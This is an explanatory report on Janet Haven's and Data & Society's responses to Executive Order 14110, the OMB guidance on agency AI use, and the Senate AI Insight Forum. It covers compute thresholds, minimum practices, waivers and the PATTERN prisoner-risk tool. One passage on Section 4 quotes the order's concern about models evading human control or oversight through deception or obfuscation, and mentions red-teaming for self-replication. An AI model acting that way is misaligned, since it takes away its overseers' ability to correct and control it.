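# Janet Haven on Biden-era federal AI policy: Executive Order 14110, the OMB guidance and the Senate AI Insight Forum

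## Who Janet Haven is and what she was responding to

Janet Haven is the executive director of Data & Society, an independent nonprofit institute that studies how data-driven technology, automation and artificial intelligence affect society. In 2023 and 2024 she responded publicly to three federal efforts on AI. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the order"), on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which helps the president manage the executive branch, was writing rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators were holding closed-door meetings with experts, called the AI Insight Forums. Haven wrote two of her responses alone and one with two colleagues. Her institute also sent OMB a formal comment that she did not sign.

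### Career, institute and committee

Haven came to AI policy mostly through grantmaking. She told ACM (2023), the professional society for computing, that she left college in the mid-1990s, when Soviet power had just collapsed and the commercial internet was arriving, and moved to Central Europe to see the political changes. She worked in technology start-ups there and lived in the region for more than fifteen years. According to Data & Society's *Executive Director* page, she also spent more than a decade at the Open Society Foundations, a large philanthropic network, where she oversaw grants on technology, human rights and governance. She then joined Data & Society as director of programs and strategy, and became its executive director in September 2017 (Data & Society, 2017). She still held the post in July 2026, when the University of Washington Information School (2026) gave her that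 title in a talk notice.

The institute, founded by the technology researcher danah boyd, combines empirical research with policy and media work, and it openly seeks technology "grounded in equity and human dignity". It typically studies practical subjects. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, her submission to the Senate, Haven (2023) cited its publications on software that manages workers, public participation in AI, and algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented studies of a system's purpose, benefits and risks.

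Haven's other public role was on the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress provided for in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The secretary of commerce, who appoints the members, named Haven to the first group in April 2022. In Data & Society's *Janet Haven Appointed to the National AI Advisory Committee* (2022), she said she hoped to help build a policy agenda that would secure "meaningful democratic control over artificial intelligence". Of the 27 founding members the U.S. Department of Commerce announced, twelve worked for companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Anthropic. Seven came from universities, and the rest came from nonprofits, a trade association and the labor federation AFL-CIO.

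The committee advises the president and the office that coordinates federal AI research, and it functions "solely as an advisory body" under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024). Its members are unpaid, and it must meet at least twice a year and report to the president and Congress at least every three years. Its remit covers American competitiveness, the state of the science, jobs, legal rights, and whether the national AI program deals adequately with ethical and safety questions. Subcommittees cannot send recommendations directly to the president because the full committee has to debate and agree on them first.

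Haven helped lead the committee's Rights, Trust and Safety working group, which could only propose advice to a committee that was itself advisory. Her March 2024 byline lists her as co-chair of the group, while the institute's current biography states that she "chaired" it. Co-chair is the safer description for this period because the byline dates from the time. Her service on the committee ended in 2025.

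Haven mentioned her membership in both of the texts she wrote alone, but she did not claim to speak for the committee in either. The charter that the department filed in September 2024 requires members to attach a disclaimer when they cite their membership in personal statements. She wrote both texts some months earlier, so the charter doesn't show what the rule was at the time.

### What an order and a memorandum can do

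The policies Haven was judging had a common ancestor. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science staff, published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper with no legal force. It set out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services:

- systems should be safe and effective;
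- they should not discriminate;
- they should protect people's data;
- people should get notice that a system is in use, and an explanation of what it does;
- people should be able to turn to a human instead.

A long technical companion described what each principle would require in practice. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public attention to AI rose sharply. The White House made AI announcements through much of 2023, the largest of which was Executive Order 14110.

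An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal departments and agencies. In *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability*, Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023) acknowledged that such orders have limited reach. A president cannot use one to create an agency or to give an existing agency new regulatory powers over private companies. He can only tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has already given them. Where Executive Order 14110 put duties on AI developers, it therefore had to rely on the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War era.

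The three also warned that an executive order is easy to undo, and President Trump revoked this one at the start of his second term. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation nullified the order but did not address what agencies had already done under it. OMB's rules for agencies, for example, stayed in place until OMB replaced them in April 2025.

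Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describe OMB as the office that carries out the president's policies for the internal operations of government, with separate arms for the budget, management and reviewing legislation. The management arm regularly issues memoranda on how agencies should buy and use technology. These memoranda bind agencies because the agencies are part of the executive branch and answer to the president, but they give OMB no authority over private companies. If a federal housing office and a private landlord had used the same software to screen tenants, only the federal office would have had to comply with OMB's rules.

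The rules reach companies only indirectly, through procurement. They cover AI that an agency buys as well as AI that it builds, so a firm that wants federal customers has a reason to make products that meet them. Haven (2024), in *The OMB Memo Shows That AI Can Be Governed*, accepted that this would have some effect on company behavior, but still called the memo's reach a "core limitation" and did not consider the memo a substitute for legislation.

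OMB had a mandate to work on AI from Congress as well as from the order. The AI in Government Act of 2020 told the office to write guidance for agencies, and when none had appeared by 2022, Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act. The order then narrowed the task by requiring minimum practices, meaning the tests, assessments and safeguards that an agency must have in place, for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These two mandates may help explain why the next administration replaced the guidance instead of just withdrawing it.

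Friedler and Selbst call documents of this sort "intermediate instruments". A president's order states principles, but civil servants need practical instructions. An OMB memorandum has to be specific enough for an agency to follow and for OMB to check, yet general enough to cover everything from software that detects invasive bullfrogs to software that estimates a veteran's risk of suicide. Much of the argument over federal AI policy in these months therefore concerned an OMB memorandum.

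OMB released a nonbinding draft of the guidance ("the draft memo") for comment on 1 November 2023, two days after the order. In its formal notice, the Office of Management and Budget (2023) gave the public until 5 December to comment. The binding version, memorandum M-24-10 ("the final memo"), followed on 28 March 2024, on the order's 150-day deadline, as Axios reported in *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024).

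### The Insight Forums

The Senate's effort had even less legal force, since all it produced at first was discussion. Schumer ran it with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. After three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the four hosted nine forums that fall as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The forums drew more than 150 experts from AI developers, chip and software suppliers, universities, think tanks, unions and civil rights groups. The topics included innovation, the workforce, elections, privacy and national security. The four senators moderated and invited all their colleagues to attend.

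The forums were private, whereas committee hearings normally take place in public, before members who can draft a bill on the subject. The group said it chose this format because it wanted "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom talk to one another. It meant the forums to supplement hearings, reasoning that AI does not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. The privacy makes the debate harder to follow afterwards. The written statements are public, but they do not show how the senators replied or how well an argument stood up when another guest challenged it.

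Haven attended the eighth forum, on 6 December 2023. Her statement gives its title as "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (in the AI industry, alignment means getting a system to behave as its developers intend). Her case for dealing with present harms first was an answer to a session with "doomsday" in its title. The working group later listed the forum in its policy roadmap under a milder name, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

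### Who signed what

| Date | Event | Author or signatory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2022 | The Blueprint | The president's science office |
| 30 October 2023 | The order | President Biden |
| 1 November 2023 | The draft memo | OMB |
| 16 November 2023 | Article on the order and the draft memo, published by the Brookings Institution | Friedler, Haven and Chen |
| 5 December 2023 | Data & Society's comment to OMB on the draft memo | Friedler and Chen |
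| 6 December 2023 | Written statement to the Senate forum | Haven |
| 28 March 2024 | The final memo | OMB |
| 29 March 2024 | Article on the final memo, in *Tech Policy Press* | Haven |

The two texts that Haven wrote alone are the best evidence of her own views. Her Senate statement is a prepared argument with footnotes. Her article on the final memo is a first reaction, published the day after the memo, when she could not yet have known how agencies would apply the rules.

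Haven wrote the Brookings article with Sorelle Friedler, its first author and a computer scientist at Haverford College, and Brian Chen, who was the institute's policy director. Her name is on the whole article, but nothing in it shows who drafted which passage.

The comment to OMB is the easiest text to credit to Haven by mistake. Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments on OMB's Advancing Governance, Innovation* (2023) is 22 pages long, far more detailed than anything she signed, and ends with two signatures, Friedler's as senior policy fellow and Chen's as policy director. Theirs were also the only names on *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum* (Friedler and Chen, 2023), which announced the comment on the institute's website eight days later. Haven was running the institute when it submitted the comment, and the Brookings article, from less than three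 weeks before, makes several of the same points, for example that agencies had left known AI systems off their public lists. She probably agreed with most of the comment, but its specific requests are the institute's, and there is no direct evidence that any of them was hers.

Friedler had previously been assistant director for data and democracy at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The author's note to her article with Selbst, a law professor, says she co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the OMB memo while in that White House job. By 5 December 2023 she was signing for the institute, so presumably her contribution was already in the draft and the comment she signed was partly about her own work.

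According to Data & Society's *Press & Announcements*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who also helped write the Blueprint, joined the institute's board in October 2022. The White House published the Blueprint that same month. The comment to OMB cites a 2018 study of predictive policing that he and Friedler wrote with three others.

The institute was therefore judging policy that its own people had helped create. Friedler and Selbst write that the final memo took substantive provisions directly from the Blueprint. A reader should probably discount the praise somewhat, especially where Friedler and colleagues present the Blueprint as the groundwork for the draft memo's protections. Their criticisms are harder to attribute to loyalty, and people who helped draft a rule tend to know its weaknesses.

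Haven's own stake was smaller, since she was not an author of the Blueprint. But she held her committee seat at the discretion of the commerce secretary in the administration whose policy she was assessing. She also cited the Blueprint as the framework in her footnote when she told the senators that a handful of core principles already underpinned "landmark policy frameworks".

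## The executive order: what she praised and what she found missing

Haven assessed the order mainly in the Brookings article, but her institute, Data & Society, had reacted earlier. On 7 November 2023 Haven, Friedler, Chen and Venkatasubramanian discussed the order at an online event. In its notice for the event, *Decoding the AI Executive Order* (2023), the institute welcomed the order's attention to "pressing real-world harms" and wrote that the key issue was now getting money and people to work quickly across the government. The notice is unsigned, so it shows the institute's view and not necessarily Haven's, but the Brookings article repeats both points at greater length.

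Friedler and colleagues liked that the accountability measures "focus on current harms and not existential risk", and they called the notion that AI will end humanity "overblown". That description fits much of the order but not all of it. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) identifies Section 4, on safety and security, as the longest section. It deals largely with weapons, hacking and models that might evade human control. Current harms come up mainly in Sections 6 to 10, which Friedler and colleagues praised most.

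### Civil rights, privacy and work

Section 7 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) concerns algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment of people by automated systems. Friedler and colleagues called the order's approach "hard accountability", because it directed agencies to enforce civil rights law and did not rely on companies' promises. The section's instructions are milder than that phrase suggests, and mostly call for meetings, guidance and reports. The attorney general had to support agencies in enforcing existing law, and the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division had to call a meeting of federal civil rights offices within 90 days. The housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on software that screens tenants. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, from sentencing to predictive policing.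 The order only encouraged independent regulators to act, because they fall outside its definition of an agency. Still, the civil rights statutes were already binding, so an agency that took the instruction to enforce them seriously could have brought cases.

On privacy, the three authors picked out a phrase at the start of Section 9, which mentions "the making of inferences about individuals" alongside the collection of data about them. They thought it could lead to a broader approach to privacy violations. Suppose a woman tells no one that she is pregnant, but a data broker's software infers it from what she buys. A rule about inferences might protect her where a rule covering only the facts she has disclosed would not. The rest of the section makes little use of the phrase, though. OMB had to review the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers and ask the public how to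 improve privacy impact assessments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a dataset can reveal about any one person. None of these tasks restricts what an agency may infer.

The worker provisions addressed both job loss from AI and the treatment of workers whose employers use it. Section 6 asked for two reports, one on the labor market and one on help for displaced workers. It also told the labor secretary to consult unions and others and publish best practices for employers, covering pay, safety and the monitoring of staff. Friedler and colleagues welcomed the attention to software already in use at work but acknowledged that these protections were "only guidance and best practices". They saw more promise in Section 7.3, which called for guidance to federal contractors on nondiscrimination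 in hiring with AI "and other technology-based hiring systems". They called that broad wording a major opportunity, presumably because an employer could not avoid the guidance by claiming that its screening software isn't AI.

The order and the draft memo together ran to well over 100 pages of tasks, and the three authors asked who would do the work. Section 10.2 of the order set out a "talent surge", including a task force and faster hiring. The authors approved, but worried that the government would take "AI talent" to mean engineers, when protecting rights also requires lawyers, social scientists and people who know fields such as health or finance. The text gives some support to that worry. The order required a review of quicker hiring for AI roles and listed four job series that the review had to include, three in computing and one for program analysts focused on AI. Other clauses do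 mention legal and policy staff, mostly in connection with training.

### The rules for large generative models

The article is much more critical of Section 4. It expresses doubt that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) needs separate rules, and favors the draft memo's approach of applying the same protections to every kind of AI.

Section 4.2, which rested on the Defense Production Act, applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be made so. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of red-teaming. Until the commerce secretary set other technical conditions, the duty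 depended on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- more than 10²⁶ operations for models in general;
- more than 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had links of over 100 gigabits a second.

Friedler and colleagues objected that the Defense Production Act confined testing and reporting to national defense and critical infrastructure, while public concern about generative AI went well beyond those areas. They were mostly right. Until NIST issued testing guidance, companies had to report tests concerning biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and, more vaguely, the use of software to "influence real or virtual events". The order's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs,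 so NIST could perhaps have added tests for them later, but it was not required to.

They also found "little substantive justification" for the size thresholds and wrote that the definitions appeared to be "copied wholesale" from a document by OpenAI and other authors. That document is almost certainly *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), which OpenAI published on its website that July. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, and one of the lead authors had a post at Brookings itself. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, calls it the main existing paper proposing such regulation.

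The order's wording is very close to the paper's in places. Anderljung and colleagues list "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" as a dangerous capability, and the order has "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Both lists also include weapons made by non-experts and powerful cyberattacks, and the paper mentions 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold. "Wholesale" still goes too far, because the order's drafters left out personalized disinformation, which is on the paper's list, and added nuclear and radiological weapons, a minimum number of parameters and the lower threshold for biological models.

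The paper supports the critics' complaint that the threshold lacks justification. It says its definition was not precise enough for regulation, gives 10²⁶ only as an example, and makes no "definite recommendation" on how to identify risky models in advance. The order's text gives no reason for the number either. Friedler and her co-authors warned that new technology might make the thresholds under-inclusive, but they did not mention that the order required the commerce secretary to update the conditions regularly.

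Their last complaint about Section 4 was that it made red-teaming the only accountability mechanism for generative AI, when the method works best in combination with others. The draft memo, by contrast, also called for impact assessments and public consultation. They described the order as requiring companies to perform red-teaming, but it required them only to hand over results. Before NIST's guidance existed, this meant the results of any relevant tests "that the company has conducted". Heim and Koessler (2024), who defend the thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, conclude that the order did not mandate red-teaming but pushed companies strongly towards it, since a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible. They make the same slip in their introduction, where they list red-teaming among the order's requirements. If their conclusion is right, the critics' case is somewhat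 stronger, because even the one method the order relied on was optional.

### A biased hiring model and a dangerous general one

Suppose a vendor trains a model to rank job applicants from a company's past hiring decisions, and the model learns to rank women lower. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. If the vendor trained the model on eight of these chips for four weeks, the training would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations. The order's general threshold is more than 16,000 times higher, so the vendor would have had nothing to report under Section 4, even if employers rejected many women because of the model's rankings.

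A rule based on use applies according to the decision the software influences, regardless of the model's size. Under the draft memo, a federal agency that wanted to use this model in hiring would have had to check it for bias. The order's closest equivalent for private employers was the guidance planned under Section 7.3, which covered only federal contractors.

Defenders of the thresholds can accept all of this. Heim and Koessler write that rules on how people apply AI should deal with bias in hiring, and that most AI regulation should not depend on compute. Their case for thresholds concerns general-purpose models, which have no particular use during training. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities can appear in such models unpredictably and go unnoticed. Someone who wants a chatbot's help in making a pathogen would ignore a requirement to assess the impact first. A list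 of known uses, such as hiring, bail and medical devices, also cannot cover an ability that nobody has discovered yet.

Compute is a practical trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold also spares small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁶-operation training run costs roughly $70 million. They admit that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because more compute does not always make a model more capable, and a more capable model is not always more dangerous. They would use it only as a first filter and base the required safeguards on tests of what a model can do.

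According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no publicly known model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by early 2024, though one appeared to have passed the lower biological threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The chatbots that had caused the public alarm were therefore probably all below the main threshold, which the drafters had set for future models. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so more and more models would cross a fixed threshold, including some that were harmless, while better algorithms would let developers build capable models without crossing it.

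The article's objections work well against treating Section 4 as a sufficient answer to generative AI, but they are much weaker against a reporting threshold that exists alongside rules on use. Anderljung and colleagues had that combination in mind, since they wanted governments to urgently address the risks of current systems and meant frontier regulation to complement that work.

### What the order left out

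Friedler and colleagues also listed things the order postponed or avoided, including any requirements for recipients of federal grants. The largest was national security. The order exempted AI used as part of a national security system from its rules on agency use, and gave officials 270 days to propose a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses. The three authors pointed out that many applications could fall within the exemption. The Biden administration did ask that the memorandum include risk practices for uses affecting the rights or safety of people in the United States. In the meantime, exempt uses had none of the protections the order promised for the rest of the government.

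The order did not ban any use of AI. The authors wanted, for example, a ban on law enforcement's use of affective computing, software that purportedly reads emotions from a face or a voice. A president cannot impose such a ban on local police by executive order, but he can impose it on federal agents, so the criticism is fair where federal law enforcement is concerned. The nearest provision required the attorney general's report on criminal justice to recommend "appropriate use limits".

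They also noted that the order promoted AI as a tool against climate change without asking companies to disclose how much energy and water their largest systems consume. In principle, this requirement would have been a small addition, because owners of large computing clusters already had to report the clusters' location and computing power. It is less clear whether the Defense Production Act could have justified questions about water.

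On research, the order called for at least four new national AI institutes, in addition to the existing 25, and one regional innovation center. Friedler and her co-authors saw no major new funding in this, though a president depends on Congress for money, so the order could hardly have promised much. They also wanted a statement, which would have cost nothing, redefining AI research as sociotechnical so that the field would include the study of a system's effects on society.

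### Revocation and what followed

The revocation the article had warned of came on Trump's first day in office in January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to King & Spalding's *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which aimed to roll back Biden's AI policies more generally. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, saw this as a reversal of the government's new arrangements for testing frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. The policy group ARI expected finished documents, such as NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, to survive the repeal.

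Compute thresholds also remained in use outside the order. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower one, 10²⁵ operations, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes training compute as still the most common way for laws to define a frontier model.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his own order on these models, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials must develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.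 Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

This partly addresses the complaint about arbitrary size thresholds, since a benchmark measures the dangerous ability directly. But the new arrangement is narrower in scope than Section 4.2, because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Like Section 4.2, it would not cover the biased hiring model.

It is also harder for outsiders to judge. The administration finalized the testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system despite the voluntary label. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which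 returned on 1 July. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

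## The OMB guidance: the protections she wanted kept and strengthened

The order only outlined the rules for agencies' own use of AI and left the details to OMB. In their Brookings article, Friedler and colleagues wrote that the order and the draft memo together prepared the federal government to be a model for accountable AI. They expected the rules to develop over time. OMB was taking comments on the draft, so the first chance to change the rules came almost at once.

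### How the rules worked

OMB published the draft memo as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and issued the final memo under the same title in March 2024. Both versions regulated AI according to its use. Agencies had to check whether each current or planned use was rights-impacting, meaning that it affected people's civil rights, opportunities or access to services, or safety-impacting, meaning that it could endanger lives, infrastructure or the environment.

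OMB listed uses of AI that it would presume to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting unless an agency showed otherwise. The draft list had 22 categories and the final one had 28, including tenant screening, medical diagnosis, emotion detection and traffic control. Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer to promote its use of AI and manage the risks. Only this officer could decide that a listed system did not meet the definitions, and only after a documented risk assessment of that system.

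The final memo set nine minimum practices for any system that counted as safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI. Before using a system, the agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, and have the results reviewed by an office that had not helped develop it. While the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it, repeat the tests at least once a year, train its operators and tell the public about it. Six more practices applied only to rights-impacting AI. They covered discrimination, consultation with affected communities, notice of adverse decisions, appeals to a human and, where practicable, a way to opt out.

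An agency that had not put these practices in place by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system. The draft had set the date at 1 August, but many commenters called that too aggressive. An agency also had to stop if it did the tests and the results were bad. For example, if it could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions.

An agency could keep using a system that did not comply only if OMB granted an extension of up to one year or the agency's Chief AI Officer waived one or more of the practices for that system. A waiver required a written finding that following the practice would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall, or would unacceptably impede the agency's critical work. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days but did not need OMB's permission.

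Finally, most agencies had to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. From 2024, the inventory had to identify which uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting and describe how the agency was managing the risks.

Little prevented an agency from ignoring these protections. OMB noted in the final memo that the document created no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system probably could not have relied on it in court. Some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its published response to comments, that it had several methods of oversight and did not want to commit to such penalties in advance.

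### One system: PATTERN

The comment that Data & Society sent to OMB on 5 December 2023 discusses PATTERN, a tool the Justice Department developed to score federal prisoners on their risk of reoffending and help determine who can leave prison early. The comment cites NPR reports from 2022 on flaws in the tool and on the department's efforts to curb racial bias in release decisions. Yet the department's inventory listed only four uses of AI and omitted PATTERN. It also omitted facial recognition services that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found the department using.

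The institute suspected that some agencies were leaving out commercial software, and that some thought their simpler tools didn't count as AI. PATTERN consists of regression models, which score a person by adding up facts about them, each weighted using data from past cases. Regression is much older than the current wave of AI, but textbooks treat it as machine learning, and the draft memo covered all machine learning.

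If the department had accepted this, PATTERN would have counted as rights-impacting from the start, because the presumption list included predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes. The department would have had to document where the tool's data came from, test it in realistic conditions and compare its accuracy across racial groups. If the tool had wrongly rated Black prisoners as high-risk more often than white prisoners, the department would have had to correct any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. A prisoner who lost a chance of early release because of the score would have been entitled to notice and, where practicable, human review.

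The department would still have had several ways to avoid the practices. Its Chief AI Officer could have waived some of them. The department could have pointed out that it built the tool under a statute, the First Step Act, and that the practices applied only where the law did not prevent them. It could also have relied on the definition of rights-impacting AI, which OMB narrowed. The draft required the system's output to be "a basis" for a decision, while the final memo required it to be "a principal basis". If officials weighed PATTERN's score alongside a prisoner's conduct and other records, the officer might have concluded that the score was not a principal basis for any decision.

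The institute had anticipated this in general terms. It asked OMB to keep the preface to the presumption list largely unchanged because the preface covered systems that "meaningfully influence" an outcome as well as those that control it, and a human often takes part in such decisions. The final preface uses a similar phrase, "significantly influence", but the new definition gave agencies a stronger argument for removing a system from the list.

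An agency that left a system off its inventory would not have needed these arguments. Outsiders would have had no waiver to read and might well not have known the system existed. They did know about PATTERN, because the department had published reviews of it elsewhere.

### What the institute asked for and what it got

In its comment, the institute mainly asked OMB to keep what it had drafted. It valued the presumption list because agencies would not have to prove again that a type of system could do harm: "Essentially, OMB has already conducted the risk assessment on their behalf." It supported the list with more than eighty footnotes on problems such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and faulty tenant background checks. OMB kept both the list and the duty not to use a failing system, which the institute had called key to the guidance's effectiveness.

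OMB also accepted some of the institute's edits to the list. The institute wanted the entries on immigration and child welfare to cover risk assessments as well as decisions, and it wanted to add software that matches children with adoptive parents. The final memo includes all of these changes, some in almost the same words. But OMB received 208 written submissions, so the institute may not have been the only one to ask for them. OMB did not adopt the institute's proposals to list housing advertisements and AI that summarizes doctors' notes.

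The larger requests had mixed results:

| What the institute asked for | Draft memo | Final memo |
|---|---|---|
| Six practices that no waiver can cover | Any practice open to waiver | Any practice open to waiver |
| A separate justification for each practice waived | Written determination, based on a risk assessment of the system | Much the same, plus yearly certification and a public summary of each waiver |
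| Duty to consult affected groups without "to the extent practicable" | Phrase included | Phrase removed |
| Data minimization | Not a minimum practice | Not a minimum practice |
| Explanations of adverse decisions | "Strongly encouraged" | Mandatory only where another rule already requires them |
| Minimum practices as clauses in contracts for AI | Recommendations on buying AI | Recommendations, with separate action to follow |
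| The same practices for federal grants | No provision | Encouraged, not required |
| Simple statistical models counted as AI | Complexity "not a relevant consideration" | No system "too simple" to qualify |

The six practices were an impact assessment, a real-world test, ongoing monitoring, action on newly discovered risks, steps to advance equity, and monitoring for discrimination. The institute considered them the "bare minimum" for any system. OMB did not explain why they could be waived. Some flexibility may be justified, since an agency facing a disease outbreak might want to use a forecasting tool before it had finished testing it. But waiving the impact assessment made little sense, because the officer first had to write a risk assessment of the system to justify the waiver, which is already a good part of the work.

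OMB made waivers more visible. Under the draft, a waiver lasted as long as the agency used the system, unless circumstances changed significantly or the officer revoked it. The final memo required the agency to certify every year that each waiver was still valid, and barred the officer from delegating the decision.

The institute worried that short-staffed agencies would decide that public meetings and requests for comment were not "practicable". OMB removed that wording but allowed agencies conducting fraud prevention or law enforcement investigations to consult a representative group instead of the people they were investigating. That seems sensible, since agencies can't consult suspects on how to investigate them. OMB also weakened the duty to act on feedback. Under the draft, an agency that received negative feedback had to consider not using the system, but under the final memo it should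 give up the system only if it concluded for itself that the use would do more harm than good.

The request for explanations probably fared worst. The institute pointed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit even when AI informs the decision. It wanted federal agencies to meet a similar standard, and argued that free software can already estimate how much each input contributed to a result, whatever the type of model. That argument is convincing for a tool like PATTERN, where a prisoner might learn that his age and criminal record counted most, but less so for a language model given a long case file, because a ranking of individual words may not explain much. OMB could have required explanations for the easier cases, but it dropped the draft's encouragement of them and only reminded agencies of their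 existing obligations.

Data minimization means collecting only the data needed for a stated purpose and deleting it when that purpose ends. The institute proposed it because the draft's minimum practices left out data privacy, one of the Blueprint's principles. But it is not easy to combine with the institute's other requests. An agency usually needs to know people's race to test a system for racial bias, and the institute's comment also proposed that inventories report how many people from each demographic group were in the training data. After hearing from commenters on both sides of this question, OMB asked agencies to work with the demographic data they could readily access.

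The minimum practices already applied to agencies that used purchased AI. The institute wanted contracts to require the vendor's cooperation, and an outside evaluator to be hired at the same time. Without a cooperation clause, an agency might have to assess a system whose data and code it could not see. The final memo allowed such an agency to send the vendor test data and obtain the results, which relies heavily on the vendor's honesty. OMB promised to address contracts in a separate action.

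OMB treated grants as outside the memo's scope, because the statutes and the order concerned agencies' own use of AI. This left a large gap. If a city police department bought crime-forecasting software with federal money, the minimum practices would apply only if the agency awarding the grant chose to require them.

The institute had the most success in getting simple models covered. In the draft, the notes on the definition of AI "may assist" in interpreting it. The institute wanted the notes to guide the interpretation and extend the definition. The final memo changed the wording to "should guide", which made it harder for an agency to argue that a regression model was too basic to report.

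### Haven's reading of the final memo

The day after OMB released the final memo, Haven wrote that anyone concerned about AI's effects on people should feel "cautiously optimistic". She didn't think the memo was perfect, and she called implementation "a major challenge". She was optimistic because she thought the memo showed that a government can set rules for AI in consultation with the people affected, enforce them and hold violators accountable. She grouped it with the European Union's recently passed AI Act and contrasted both with years of voluntary commitments by companies.

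She drew three points from the text. The first was that government has a duty to check its own decisions to use AI on people, because a democratic government owes the public a protection that even a well-intentioned company does not. The second was that "tech can't fix the tech". Technical tests alone cannot show what a system will do to people, so an agency has to judge it in the setting where it will operate and ask the people it will affect. Third, she welcomed the memo's recognition that some uses are riskier than others and need sustained attention.

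Of these points, the one about consultation was the most generous to OMB. The guidance did require agencies to consult, but only on rights-impacting AI. A Chief AI Officer could waive the requirement, and the agency decided what to do with the answers.

Her main worry was the broad discretion given to each agency's Chief AI Officer, which she called "perhaps the weakest part of the policy" if the job went to someone who did not prioritize rights and safety. The memo's text supports her concern. Its 21 listed duties for the officer include advocating the benefits of AI within the agency and to the public, overseeing compliance with the risk rules, and granting waivers from them. The officer could also carry out the "independent" evaluation of any system he or she had not been directly involved in developing. Some commenters had asked OMB to require Chief AI Officers at law enforcement agencies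 to have civil rights expertise, but OMB preferred a general standard that would suit agencies of every size and mission.

Part of Haven's remedy was for agencies to choose officers committed to governance and to support the experts who would do the testing and handle civil rights and privacy cases. She also thought the new AI Governance Boards, committees of senior officials at the larger agencies, could help agencies learn from one another. Under the draft, the agency's deputy head chaired the board, and its members included civil rights and privacy officials. The board could in principle have restrained an overenthusiastic officer, but the officer, not the board, had the power to waive a practice.

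She also called for independent monitoring of how agencies carried out the memo, and for research into whether its methods worked. Researchers and advocates could examine the inventories and published waivers. PATTERN is a good argument for independent monitoring, because outsiders noticed that it was missing. Finally, she was concerned that the memo applied only to federal agencies, so she wanted Congress to legislate.

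The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had different priorities. It began its recommendations on the draft with the wholesale exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems, and it also wanted OMB to oversee the exemptions that kept some uses out of public inventories. The American Civil Liberties Union was closer to Data & Society in approach. Its *Request for Comments* (2023) highlighted many provisions that would protect civil rights and recommended ways to strengthen others.

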